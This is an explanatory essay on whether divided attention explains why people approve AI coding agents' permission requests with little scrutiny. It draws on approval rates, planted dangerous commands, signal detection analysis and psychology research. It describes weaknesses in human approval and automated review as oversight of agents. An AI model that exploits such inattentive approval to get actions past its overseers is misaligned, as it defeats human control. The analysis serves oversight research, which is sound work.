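# Does continuous partial attention explain automation complacency when people approve AI agents' actions in real time?

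## How people approve an AI agent's actions, and what the question asks

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions such as editing files, running programs, searching the web or sending mail. Before a consequential action, many agents send an approval request, a message that names the action, and wait for a person to allow or refuse it. The person who answers, called the approver, is usually busy with something else.

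Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). When a research vendor inserted one dangerous command into the sessions of 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% of them refused it. One proposed explanation is continuous partial attention, the writer Linda Stone's term for constantly scanning several streams of information without giving full attention to any one. A developer with an editor, a chat window and two agents open looks like a clear example, but several other causes could produce the same behavior, and telling them apart takes some work.

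Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to override or stop high-risk AI systems, and Singapore's governance framework asks organisations to define checkpoints where a human must approve an agent's action. Yet Anthropic and Perplexity, responding to a consultation by the US standards institute NIST, both identified approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. People get used to the prompts and stop examining them, so approval stops working as a safeguard. The remedy depends on the cause. Fewer interruptions would help a distracted approver but would do little for one who reads every word and cannot tell what the command does.

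### One request from start to finish

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why a program no longer builds, then turns to her email. The agent reads some files and produces a tool call, which is structured text that specifies a tool and what to do with it. Here the tool is the shell, which passes typed commands to the operating system, and the command is `rm -rf build`, which deletes the "build" folder and everything in it.

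The model only writes the call, so nothing has happened to the folder yet. Ordinary software around the model checks the call against its permission rules before carrying it out. In Claude Code's Manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the software pauses before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. If the user has already allowed this kind of command, it runs. Otherwise the software holds the call and shows a prompt.

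The prompt appears while the developer is in the middle of writing an email. She switches windows, recalls what she had asked for and reads the command. She has to decide what the command would do on this machine and whether that is part of the task she set. Deleting the folder is harmless if it holds only files that the next build will recreate, but a colleague would lose work if their only copy of something is there. The command looks the same in both cases. She can allow it once, allow it and tell the software not to ask again, or refuse. Then she goes back to her email, and a minute later the agent asks for something else.

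For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said that they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower. In the interviews, one practitioner found it exhausting to pay attention to each request, and another objected that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of being faster.

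### What designers can change

The prompt in this example is one design among many. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 of them ask for approval while the agent works. Most ask about one command or call at a time. Devin, a coding agent, asks its user to approve a whole plan and later the finished code changes. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asks when an action would leave its sandbox, a walled-off part of the machine where it can work freely. How much users are asked to approve at once seems to affect their decisions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single requests. Attention may not explain this gap, since a plan contains more that a user might want to change.

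Products differ as much in what they show. Some ask little more than whether to allow the action. Claude Code and many others print the raw command, which helps an approver who can read it. Richer prompts explain the risk, show a file change line by line, or give a summary that expands into details. Wang and colleagues point out that the richest displays accompany plans and file changes, while the requests people see most often come with a bare line of text. That line can be legible and still uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

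What the approval screen shows can greatly affect how often people approve harmful actions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them harmful, on one of four screens. The first gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact details of the call, and the third added the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth had the same facts as the third but stated the combined consequence in a sentence or two. Volunteers approved 55.0% of harmful requests with only the short description, 32.5% with the log and 24.2% with the stated consequence. Most of the improvement came from the added information, and the gap between the last two screens is small enough to be chance.

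Designers also try to reduce the number of approval requests. The most common method is a button that permanently allows an action, and each click expands what the agent may do without approval. A sandbox works better if it is set up correctly. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure of 84% fewer prompts with sandboxing. Other products accept one approval for a whole session or let the user turn the prompts off.

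Since that survey, which found no product that used a model to judge whether an action matched the user's intent, some products have adopted automated review, in which a separate model checks the agent's proposed actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 would have interrupted a user. When a second agent reviewed the 720, three still interrupted a user. Claude Code now starts most interactive sessions with automated review too. People still approve some actions, though. Claude Code starts in Manual mode for organisations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, and OpenAI lists the user as the default reviewer of Codex's requests.

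### Telling a good approver from a bad one

An approval rate of 97% does not prove that nobody is checking the requests. The counts below are invented. Suppose an agent sends 10,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. The base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful, is then 1 in 1,000.

| Approver | Harmful requests refused (of 10) | Harmless requests refused (of 9,990) | Catch rate | False refusal rate | Approval rate |
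|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Perfect | 10 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 99.9% |
| Careful | 8 | 100 | 80% | 1.0% | 98.9% |
| Careless | 1 | 299 | 10% | 3.0% | 97.0% |
| Never refuses | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The catch rate is the share of harmful requests that the approver refuses, and the false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests they refuse. A perfect approver approves 99.9% of these requests, almost the same as an approver who never refuses. The careless approver has the lowest approval rate of the four, refusing thirty times as many requests as there are harmful ones, but still approves nine of the ten harmful requests. Anthropic takes its 97% approval rate to suggest that many users click reflexively, while granting that most requests are probably safe. The planted commands support the claim about reflexive clicking, but the approval rate alone does not.

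A catch rate can also mislead, because anyone can reach 100% by refusing everything. Hossain and colleagues therefore also report how often volunteers refused harmless requests. The catch rate rose from 45.0% with their barest screen to 75.8% with their best one, but the false refusal rate also rose, from 8.3% to 14.2%. The volunteers may have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or only more suspicious.

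Signal detection theory gives a way to answer. Suppose that each request leaves the approver with an impression of how dangerous it looks. Harmful requests look more dangerous on average, but the two sets of impressions overlap. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The response criterion is the point on the scale beyond which the approver refuses, or in other words how strong the evidence of harm must be. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the same two measures to overseers who accept or reject an AI system's recommendations. If both sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal width, the measures are

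sensitivity: *d′* = z(catch rate) − z(false refusal rate)

response criterion: *c* = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false refusal rate)]

where z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. A higher *c* means a greater reluctance to refuse. In the invented table the careful approver has a sensitivity of about 3.2 and the careless one about 0.6. For Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, the pooled counts give a sensitivity of roughly 1.3 on the barest screen and 1.8 on the best, while the criterion falls from about 0.75 to 0.19. So the answer is both: they told the requests apart better, and they were readier to refuse.

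Reluctance to refuse is sometimes justified. According to *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), the best criterion depends on the base rate, on sensitivity and on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose the base rate of harmful requests is 1 in 1,000, and approving a harmful request is 100 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. The approver should then refuse only when what she sees is about ten times more likely to come from a harmful request than from a harmless one (999 to 1, divided by 100). Someone who has learned that harm is rare should therefore lean towards approving, but how far depends on how bad each error is, which she may not know.

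An approver who skims takes in less of what separates a harmful request from a harmless one, so inattention should lower sensitivity. Learning to expect harmless requests should mainly raise the criterion. Both effects can occur together, and an experiment that records only how many harmful requests approvers catch cannot separate them. Sensitivity can also be low because the prompt omits the relevant cue, in which case reading it more closely will not help. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which also treats oversight as signal detection, distinguishes whether the relevant cues are available from whether the overseer can detect them.

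### Continuous partial attention, complacency and bias

Stone, a former executive at Apple and Microsoft, told Jenkins in the interview *Multitasking and Continuous Partial Attention* that she coined the phrase "continuous partial attention" in 1997. She had watched graduate students at New York University hold four chat conversations while they talked on the phone, answered email and noticed who was walking past. Stone's *FAQ* defines the phrase as paying partial attention, continuously, in an effort not to miss anything. Knowledge at Wharton quotes a version in which it means "keeping one major item in focus while scanning our surroundings" for anything else that needs attention.

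In *Beyond Simple Multi-Tasking*, Stone contrasts continuous partial attention with simple multitasking. People multitask to get more done, she writes, and at least one of their tasks is more or less automatic, such as stirring soup while talking on the phone. In continuous partial attention, people want to miss nothing, and they combine activities that both demand thought, such as writing an email during a conference call. She says cognitive scientists call this complex multitasking. She also describes people in this state as constantly on high alert. She thinks the habit serves people well in small doses, but that large doses compromise their ability to reflect and make decisions.

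An approver fits this description only in part. Writing code and judging a shell command both demand thought, and the request arrives as one more alert. But the software waits for an answer, so the approver is unlikely to miss the request, though they may miss the harm in it. *Continuous Partial Attention* (Ito, 2004) quotes Stone's phrase "scanning incoming alerts for the one best thing to seize upon", and a request to delete a build folder is seldom the best thing among the alerts. The practitioner who complained of clicking every ten seconds wanted speed, which is the motive Stone assigns to multitasking. If approving has become as automatic as stirring soup, it counts as simple multitasking under her distinction, and the open question is how it became automatic. Stone's account is also based on observation and includes no scale for measuring continuous partial attention. To test it, researchers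 need a stand-in, such as a second demanding task that they can add or remove.

Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little because it usually works, and so missing its failures. An approver who has stopped reading commands after seeing two hundred harmless ones is complacent. Automation bias means following an automated system's advice instead of checking the evidence oneself, as when an approver relies on the agent's note that a command "removes temporary files" instead of reading the command. The two are hard to separate in practice, because a request to run a command already implies that running it is a good idea. Neither definition mentions a second task, so an approver with nothing else to do could in principle be as complacent as a busy one. Whether that happens has to be tested by experiment.

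### Three predictions

If continuous partial attention explains why approvers let harmful actions through, three things should be true.

1. Catch rates fall when approvers divide their attention. Given the same requests and a second task, they should refuse fewer of the harmful ones, and their sensitivity should drop.
2. Catch rates recover when approvers stop dividing it. With the second task gone and the same prompts on the screen, they should catch most of what they had missed.
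3. Errors lean in the direction that research on mental load and risk predicts.

Recovery is the harder test to pass. A second task might lower approvers' catch rate by ten percentage points, while undistracted approvers still miss half of the harmful requests. Divided attention would then contribute to the failure but leave most of it unexplained.

Distracted people could err in either direction. They might approve requests without checking them properly, or they might become wary and refuse requests they have no time to understand. If research finds that they become wary, divided attention alone should make them wrongly refuse more requests, and near-universal approval would need another cause. Complacency is one candidate. If it is the cause, the share of bad requests that approvers catch should depend on the agent's track record, falling after a long run of good behaviour even when approvers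 have nothing else to do.

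## What divided attention does to critical evaluation

Researchers cannot test these predictions directly on continuous partial attention because it has no accepted scale. Popular accounts still attribute weaker working memory, more errors, poorer decisions and higher stress to it, among other effects. The studies behind these claims mostly measured something else. Some compared people who habitually use many media at once with people who do not, and others interrupted people at work or gave them a second task while they judged a message. The Online Vigilance Scale, which Reinecke and colleagues published in 2018, is probably the closest thing to a measure of Stone's motive, the wish to miss nothing. It measures how much people think about, watch and react to what is happening online, but not how well they judge what they find there.

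This borrowed evidence applies to different parts of an approval. The developer with the build folder had to notice the prompt, read the command, recall her request and judge whether the command fitted it. She could notice the prompt and read the command correctly but still misjudge whether it fitted.

### People who habitually use many media at once

Research on media multitasking, the use of several media at the same time, took off with an experiment by Ophir, Nass and Wagner at Stanford in 2009. They asked students how many hours they spent on each of 12 media, and how often they used the others at the same time. From the answers they computed a media multitasking index:

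index = Σ (*mᵢ* × *hᵢ*) ÷ Σ *hᵢ*

where *hᵢ* is the hours spent on medium *i* and *mᵢ* is roughly how many other media the person uses along with it. The index is therefore an average over a typical hour of media use. It does not count hours, so someone who watches television with a laptop open for one hour a day can score the same as someone who does it for sixteen.

Ophir and colleagues then compared heavy multitaskers, who were at least one standard deviation above the average, with light multitaskers, who were at least one below it, in groups of 15 to 22 students. In the first test, students had to remember two items while ignoring up to six others. In the second, they watched a stream of letters and pressed one key for an X that followed an A and another for anything else. In the third, they judged whether each item matched the one shown two or three places earlier, and in the fourth,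 they switched between classifying numbers and letters. Heavy multitaskers did worse on all four, and Ophir and colleagues concluded that they were easier to distract.

The letter test produced the largest difference, but Rioja, Cekic and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the link between media multitasking and attention across three samples*, point out that the heavy multitaskers were slower on it with about the same sensitivity, meaning they told targets from non-targets about as well as anyone else. For an approver with no deadline, a delay of a fraction of a second matters far less than a wrong answer.

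In *Cognitive control in media multitaskers*, Wiradhany and Nieuwenstein (2017) reran the original test programs, first with 23 students in Indonesia and then with 30 in the Netherlands. The table compares the original results with the Dutch ones. The figures are Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations (a different quantity from the sensitivity *d′*). A positive number means that heavy multitaskers did worse.

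| How heavy multitaskers differed | Original | Dutch replication | Significant in replication |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Memory suffered more from distracting items | 0.68 | 0.43 | No |
| Slower to respond to an X after an A | 1.19 | 1.26 | Yes |
| Slower to respond to an X after another letter | 1.19 | 0.48 | No |
| False matches rose more as the memory task got harder | 0.84 | under 0.01 | No |
| Slower when the task switched | 0.97 | 0.66 | Yes |
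| Slower when the task repeated | 0.83 | 0.63 | No |
| Lost more time by switching | 0.96 | 0.46 | No |

Over both replications, five of the 14 tests reached significance, and only two showed convincing evidence in a stricter Bayesian analysis. Thirteen of the 14 differences went in the same direction as in the original study, but this is weaker support than it seems because the same few people took every test. If one group happened to contain more distractible students, that would affect all the results.

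Wiradhany and Nieuwenstein also pooled 39 results from their own and earlier experiments and got an average *d* of 0.17. That may be too high, because many small experiments reported large effects and few reported none, which suggests that null results went unpublished. Correcting for this lowered the estimate to 0.07 by one method and 0.001 by another. An experiment would need 428 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.17, and Ophir and colleagues had about 20.

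Later evidence is mixed. Parry and le Roux (2021), in *“Cognitive Control in Media Multitaskers” Ten Years On*, combined 118 assessments and found a small association between media multitasking and cognitive control, which varied with the ability tested and how researchers measured it. Elbe, Eriksson Sörman and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting attention shifting abilities from self-reported media multitasking*, found that heavier multitaskers lost less time when switching between tasks, the reverse of one of the original results.

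The best evidence for a real link comes from Rioja and colleagues, who tested 924 people from two online platforms and a university. People who did more media multitasking reported more attention problems (a correlation of 0.20) and did worse on a test of sustained attention (0.21). In the test, which somewhat resembles approving requests, pictures fade into one another, and people press a key for the common kind but must hold back for a rare one. The correlation is about two and a half times what Wiradhany and Nieuwenstein's uncorrected average implies, and a sample this large is much less likely to produce a chance result. Rioja and colleagues attribute some of the earlier disagreement to differences in samples and questionnaires. Still, a correlation of 0.21 means media multitasking accounts for only about 4% of the variation in scores.

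It also doesn't show that multitasking damages attention. Abrahamse, Parry and le Roux (2026), in *Media-multitasking and attentional control*, describe three other possible explanations. People who were already easily distracted may take up multitasking. Others may be able to concentrate but choose to spread their attention widely. Something else, such as stress, could affect both multitasking and attention. Nearly all the studies measured habits and abilities at one point in time, so they can't separate these explanations. A trial that changed people's habits and followed them over time could help separate them.

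Even if heavy multitasking leaves people with a lasting weakness, that weakness is a poor explanation for most approvals of harmful commands. It should lead heavy multitaskers to approve more of these commands than light multitaskers do, even in a quiet room with a single window open, and a company could respond by choosing its approvers differently or by training them. But about six in seven of the testers who met a planted command let it through, and a trait that accounts for only a few percent of the variation between people does little to explain a failure that most of them share. Almost everyone may now multitask enough to be affected, though comparisons between heavy and light multitaskers could not reveal that.

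### What an interruption costs

A momentary state, by contrast, would affect anyone who is busy when the request arrives, including people who rarely multitask, and it would pass once they were no longer busy. The remedy would be to change when requests arrive or what else the approver is doing. Abrahamse and colleagues report broad agreement that media multitasking immediately harms performance on the task at hand, whatever its long-term effects. Most of the literature on habitual multitaskers does not measure that immediate harm, as the review *Smartphones and Cognition* points out, but experiments on interruption do.

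An approval request interrupts the approver's own work and returns her to a task she gave the agent some minutes ago, after she has been thinking about other things. Researchers who study such returns measure the resumption lag, which is the delay between the end of an interruption and the first step back on the old task, and count the mistakes that follow. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (2014), Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick had people repeat a series of steps, each with its own rule, and keep track of their place from memory. A short typing task occasionally interrupted them. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which people resumed at the wrong step, and those averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it.

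People in this experiment applied each rule as accurately as before, but often to the wrong step. In an approval, the closest equivalent to knowing which step they were on is recalling the context. The developer can still read `rm -rf build` and know what it does, but she may have forgotten whether the agent had any reason to delete that folder, or that a colleague mentioned keeping something there. An approval prompt can supply some of this context, whereas Altmann and colleagues deliberately gave no reminder. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved far fewer harmful requests when the screen showed the original instructions and a log, which fits with context being important. However, those volunteers had never known the context, so their improvement does not measure how much a real approver forgets.

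In *Why Is It So Hard to Do My Work?* (2009), Leroy studied what people carry over from one task to the next. She gave participants word puzzles, varying whether they could finish and whether they worked under time pressure, and then had them read résumés and choose whom to hire. Between the two tasks, she measured how quickly they recognised words connected with the puzzles, to gauge how much the puzzles were still on their minds. Leroy called these lingering thoughts attention residue. People who had left the puzzles unfinished kept thinking about them and did worse on the hiring task. People let go of the puzzles most completely when they had finished them under time pressure, so finishing alone was not enough.

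Judging résumés is closer to judging a command than most laboratory tasks are, and an approver with a half-written email is like Leroy's participants with a half-solved puzzle. Leroy and Glomb's follow-up study, *Tasks Interrupted* (2018), showed that people who expected to be rushed when they returned to the interrupted work did worse on the task that had interrupted them. Briefly noting where they had stopped and what they would do next reduced the problem. An approver could do the same before opening a request, or could finish the email first, because the agent will wait. Neither would make much sense for a developer who gets a request every ten seconds.

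Interruptions do not always lower the quality of work. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), Mark, Gudith and Klocke had 48 students answer emails in the role of a human resources manager, and interrupted some of them with questions. The interrupted students finished sooner and wrote the emails no worse, though they reported more stress, frustration and effort. They seem to have compensated by working faster. Working faster may be safe when writing a familiar kind of email, because a poor sentence is visible on the page. But a hurried check of a command leaves no visible sign of what was missed, so the approver may never find out that she skipped something.

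### Judging a message while doing something else

Social psychologists have tested whether distracted people can tell a good case from a bad one, which neither line of research addresses directly. The experimenters give people a second task while they take in an argument or a piece of evidence.

In *Distraction Can Enhance or Reduce Yielding to Propaganda* (1976), Petty, Wells and Brock played students a recorded message about tuition fees. Some heard arguments that were easy to refute and others heard arguments that were hard to refute. While they listened, they noted where on a screen an X appeared, and the experimenters varied the distraction by changing how often it appeared. Afterwards the students said how far they agreed with the message and wrote down what they had been thinking. Distraction made the weak message more persuasive and the strong message less so, because it gave students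 less chance to find holes in a poor argument or warm to a good one.

Distraction thus narrowed the gap between good and bad messages. In signal detection terms, this is a loss of sensitivity, as the first prediction requires, rather than a general drift towards agreement. If requests work like these messages, a distracted approver should let more harmful actions through but also refuse more harmless ones. That makes it harder to explain an approval rate of 97% by distraction. However, a request to run a command contains little argument and may not prompt thoughts for or against it in the same way.

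Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone found a more one-sided effect in *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read* (1993), where distraction led people to treat false statements as true. Participants read reports of robberies that crawled across a screen, and knew that any statement in red was false. Some of the false statements made the crime sound worse, and others made it sound milder. Half of the participants also had to watch for a particular digit as they read, and all of them then recommended a prison sentence. The distracted participants recommended sentences nearly twice as long when the false statements had made the crime sound worse as when they had made it sound milder. For the other participants, the false statements made little difference. The distracted participants also tended to remember false statements as true.

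Gilbert and colleagues explain this by proposing that people accept a statement as they understand it, and need further effort to reject it. A second task interferes with that effort, so an agent's note that a command "removes temporary files" would be accepted by default. On this account, distraction would shift errors towards approval, at least where the request comes with a reassuring description. However, Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann, in *You Don't Have to Believe Everything You Read* (2009), showed that people can reject false statements even with a second task if they already know enough about the subject. A developer who has used `rm -rf` for years may see the danger at a glance, so the same amount of distraction should hurt them less than a developer who has never met the command and would have to stop and work it out.

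These experiments come closest to the judging step of an approval, but they probably exaggerate how much divided attention affects it. Petty's students could not pause the recording, and Gilbert's readers could not stop the text. An approval prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it, so the approver can put the email aside, read the command twice and look inside the folder. If she decides while distracted, she has at some level chosen to do so.

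### Why a request gets so little attention

That choice is easier to understand if attention is something people allocate. Several recent works treat it this way, including *Mapping attention across multiple media tasks* (2023), which reports that people handling several media tasks at once divided their attention according to how rewarding and how effortful each task was, rather than putting a "primary" task first and giving the remainder to a "secondary" one. A rewarding side task drew even more attention when the main task was hard.

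Abrahamse and colleagues suggest a theoretical reason why laboratory results on multitaskers disagree. Concentrating takes effort and time that could go to something else, so people concentrate only as much as they think is worthwhile, which is often well below their limit. A single test result therefore reflects how hard someone tried that day as well as how well they can concentrate, but researchers have tended to treat it as a measure of ability alone.

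Checking a command is unrewarding because it takes effort and almost always ends in the same approval the approver would have given without checking. She might therefore only glance at requests even when she has plenty of attention to spare, and fill the time with email because her review seems unnecessary. Her divided attention would then be partly a result of what she has learned about requests, and taking away the email would not make her read them. Testing whether catch rates recover without the email, as the second prediction requires, would distinguish this explanation from a true shortage of attention.

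### Whether approvers work in this state

People who run agents seem to be short of attention, at least at one company. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026), Anthropic's study of its own workforce, reports that by August 2026 agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck, and estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write.

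That average varies widely by department. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) reports estimates of how long an employee would need to read a week's output at 250 words a minute. The estimate is 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, and 43 in finance and accounting. In engineering and research it is 424 hours, or more than six million words, though a week has only 168 hours. This is information overload, meaning that more arrives than a person can process in the time available, so even a disciplined engineer has to decide what to skip.

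Employees' descriptions of their days also resemble Stone's account of constant alerts. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) takes its title from one employee's words. The share of interactive sessions that employees devote to managing agents, which includes building tools to keep track of them, rose from 10% to 22%. Hochstein quotes an engineer who compared the agents to children who use the same tone to ask for help with a juice box as with a bleeding finger. If every request sounds equally urgent, approvers may notice all of them and still not know which one deserves a careful look.

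It is less clear how much of this concerns approvals. Agent output includes code, summaries and reports, while an approval request is often a single line. An engineer can read one command before allowing it, even if they could never read six million words a week. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for a person. That could include time when an agent has finished its task and needs a new instruction, or when its user is in a meeting. The median employee now spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Automated review has also taken over many routine permissions in Claude Code, so much of the waiting may be unrelated to approvals and may not mean that approvers are overworked.

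Long waits are slight evidence against the idea that approvers click without looking up, because someone who answered every prompt by reflex would not keep agents waiting for long. More likely, people leave their agents alone for a while, come back to several requests at once and clear them quickly. They would then have lost context and have unfinished work elsewhere, the two conditions under which people performed worst in the interruption experiments. To confirm this, researchers would need to record what approvers were doing just before each request and how long they looked at the request, then compare their answers to harmful and harmless requests. Wilmers and colleagues measured workload and output but did not test whether the busiest employees approved more harmful actions than the rest.

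## Whether mental load makes approvers more cautious

Popular accounts of continuous partial attention also claim that it makes people more risk-averse, because someone with too much to take in cannot weigh the options properly and settles for the safer one. If this is true and refusing a request is the safer option, busy approvers should refuse more requests, and something other than divided attention must explain why they refuse so few.

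### The experiment behind the claim

The paper cited in support, *Neural sources of performance decline during continuous multitasking* (Al-Hashimi, Zanto and Gazzaley, 2015), tested how steering affects responses to signs in a driving game, not whether mental load makes approvers more cautious. Thirty-one adults played the game in a brain scanner. Signs flashed up for 0.4 seconds, and players had to press a button for a green circle and ignore all other signs. In one condition the car drove itself. In the other, players also steered it along a winding, hilly road. Steering slowed their average response from 514 to 531 milliseconds and made no difference to their accuracy, which stayed above 96%.

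The experiment did not measure risk preference, because participants never chose between a safe option and a risky one. It found a delay of about a sixtieth of a second. Al-Hashimi and colleagues point out that a delay can matter to a driver approaching a stop sign, but an approval prompt stays open until the person responds. Accuracy did not change, which is slight evidence against the idea that a second task impairs judgement, though telling a green circle from a red one takes far less thought than working out what a command will delete.

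### Choosing between gambles under load

Economists have tested the claim directly by having people remember a number while choosing between gambles. Remembering the number adds to cognitive load, the demand that tasks place on working memory at one time. In these experiments, a person counts as risk-averse if she takes a sure payment over a gamble that pays at least as much on average.

One of the earliest tests, reported in *Who is “Behavioral”?* (Benjamin, Brown and Shapiro, 2012), involved only 37 pupils at a high school in Santiago. They made a series of choices and had to remember seven digits during half of the sections. Some choices were between a sure 250 pesos (about 50 US cents) and an even chance of a stated sum or nothing. Load made no clear difference to these. Another section replaced the sure payment with a mild gamble that paid 200 or 300 pesos. There, load reduced by 33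 percentage points the estimated probability that a pupil would always pick the option with the higher average payoff. Benjamin and colleagues interpreted this as an increase in risk aversion but urged caution. Load did not consistently lower the pupils' scores on a maths quiz, which suggests that the experiment had little power to detect its effects.

In *The Effect of Cognitive Load on Economic Decision Making*, Deck and Jahedi (2015) asked participants to remember either one digit or eight while making a range of economic decisions. Participants chose more cautiously when remembering eight, and much of the effect came from those whose arithmetic suffered most under load. To test whether the method mattered, Deck, Jahedi and Sheremeta (2021), in *On the consistency of cognitive load*, compared number memorisation with a visual pattern task, an auditory recall task and time pressure. They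 found more risk aversion in lottery choices under all four. Time pressure is probably the closest of these to an approver's situation.

The replication found a smaller effect, if any. In *The effect of cognitive load on economic decision-making*, Ball, Katz and colleagues (2022) used Deck and Jahedi's software to repeat their first experiment with 198 people at Virginia Tech, having registered in advance what would count as success. In each gambling round, participants chose between a sure payment and a gamble with an even chance of paying slightly more than double that amount or nothing. Some rounds presented the same amounts as losses from a starting sum. In the original experiment, 112 people at the University of Arkansas chose the gamble 53.0% of the time when remembering one digit, and 5.4 percentage points less often when remembering eight. At Virginia Tech the drop was 0.5 points,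 with a margin of error of about three points either way, which rules out an effect as large as the original estimate. Remembering eight digits did strain participants, lowering their scores on arithmetic problems by 6.9 points.

Ball and colleagues split their participants by performance on arithmetic, memory and a short test of reflective thinking, but found no subgroup that behaved like the Arkansas sample. They suspect that the two groups of students divided their effort differently. Arkansas students recalled 43% of the eight-digit numbers and Virginia Tech students recalled 36%, so the Arkansas students may have put more effort into remembering and had less left for the gambles.

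Dominiak and Duersch (2024), in *Choice under uncertainty and cognitive load*, found instead that mental load made people less cautious. They divided 259 people in Heidelberg into three groups, who had to remember nothing, two digits or six digits during each decision. One decision was between €5 for sure and an even chance of €10 or nothing, with 10 cents added to the gamble. Of those with no load, 79% chose the sure payment, compared with 64% of those remembering two digits and 67% of those remembering six. This result is fragile, because six digits had no stronger effect than two, and the effect weakened or disappeared when Dominiak and Duersch left out people who had forgotten a number, or people who had chosen €5 over €5.10 in another decision. Among the earlier experiments they surveyed, four found more risk aversion under load, one found less and two found no change.

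Load therefore probably has little effect on how cautious people are, and the direction of any effect is still uncertain. All these gambles had stated odds, which an approver does not have. Dominiak and Duersch also tested unknown odds by letting people bet on either a bag with 50 blue and 50 green marbles or a bag with an unknown mixture. With no load, 63% of people avoided the unknown bag both times they had the choice, compared with 61% when they had six digits to remember.

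### Caution or mistakes

*Taxing Cognitive Capacities Reduces Choice Consistency Rather Than Preference* (Olschewski, Rieskamp and Scheibehenne, 2018) suggests why such similar experiments disagree. In three experiments, people made choices about gambles, delayed rewards and strategic games while comparing each item in a stream with one they had met several items before. The researchers then fitted a mathematical model that separates what people prefer from how consistently they act on it. Load mostly made people less consistent and changed their preferences little.

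Mental load can seem to change people's preferences when it only makes their choices less consistent. Suppose someone normally takes the sure payment eight times in ten, and load makes some of her choices random. She will take it less often and look bolder. Someone who normally takes it two times in ten will take it more often and look more cautious. Both rates move towards 50%, as do most of the figures that Ball and colleagues and Dominiak and Duersch report for choices with known odds.

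| Choice | Little or no load | High load |
|---|---:|---:|
| Arkansas: gamble over a sure gain | 59.5% | 52.7% |
| Arkansas: gamble over a sure loss | 45.7% | 43.9% |
| Virginia Tech: gamble over a sure gain | 61.4% | 56.8% |
| Virginia Tech: gamble over a sure loss | 44.6% | 48.3% |
| Heidelberg: sure €5 over a gamble | 78.7% | 67.1% |
| Heidelberg: better of two lotteries | 87.6% | 69.4% |
| Heidelberg: two-stage version of a lottery, for 10 cents extra | 60.7% | 55.3% |

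Six of the seven shares moved towards 50%. Several of the changes are too small to be significant on their own, and the Virginia Tech changes shrink when Ball and colleagues compare people only with themselves. Still, random mistakes under load would explain how it could seem to make people more cautious in Arkansas and bolder in Heidelberg.

The choice between two lotteries is the most informative, because a taste for risk or safety cannot explain it. Both lotteries paid either €5 or €10. The better one had a 75% chance of paying €10, compared with 50% for the other, and came with an extra 10 cents. With no load, 12% of people picked the worse lottery, and with six digits to remember, 31% did. Yet people under load still chose €5.10 over €5, a comparison they could make at a glance. If the same holds for approvals, a busy developer will still refuse an obviously destructive command but may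 miss the danger in one whose effects she has to trace through a script.

Researchers studying cognitive ability have also mistaken decision errors for risk preferences. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, a meta-analysis of 62 results from 30 studies, found no credible link between ability and risk aversion. People with lower ability made more errors, which many tests of risk preference count as a liking for risk.

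Random mistakes do not explain near-universal approval either, because they mostly add refusals when someone already approves almost everything. If mental load turned one answer in ten into a coin toss, an approver who would otherwise allow 97% of requests would allow about 92%.

### What more caution would do to approvals

An invented example shows how caution bears on the decision to approve. Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is harmful and that allowing it costs 500 minutes of repair work. Refusing a harmless request costs 2 minutes, while the approver explains herself and the agent looks for another way. If she answers without reading, the average costs per request are

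approving: 0.001 × 500 = 0.5 minutes

refusing: 0.999 × 2 ≈ 2 minutes

Approving an action without reading it loses, on average, a quarter as much time as refusing it without reading it. An approver who cares only about saving time should therefore approve whatever she doesn't read, however much attention she has to spare. Refusing unread actions makes sense only if she gives the harm about four times its actual weight, for example by treating the 500 minutes as 2,000 or the odds as 1 in 250.

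Risk aversion gives large losses extra weight in just this way. A simple way to express it is to let the discomfort of a loss grow as its cost raised to a power *a*, where *a* = 1 means that the approver is neutral about risk and a higher *a* means that she is more averse to it. Blind refusal becomes the better choice when

0.001 × 500ᵃ > 0.999 × 2ᵃ

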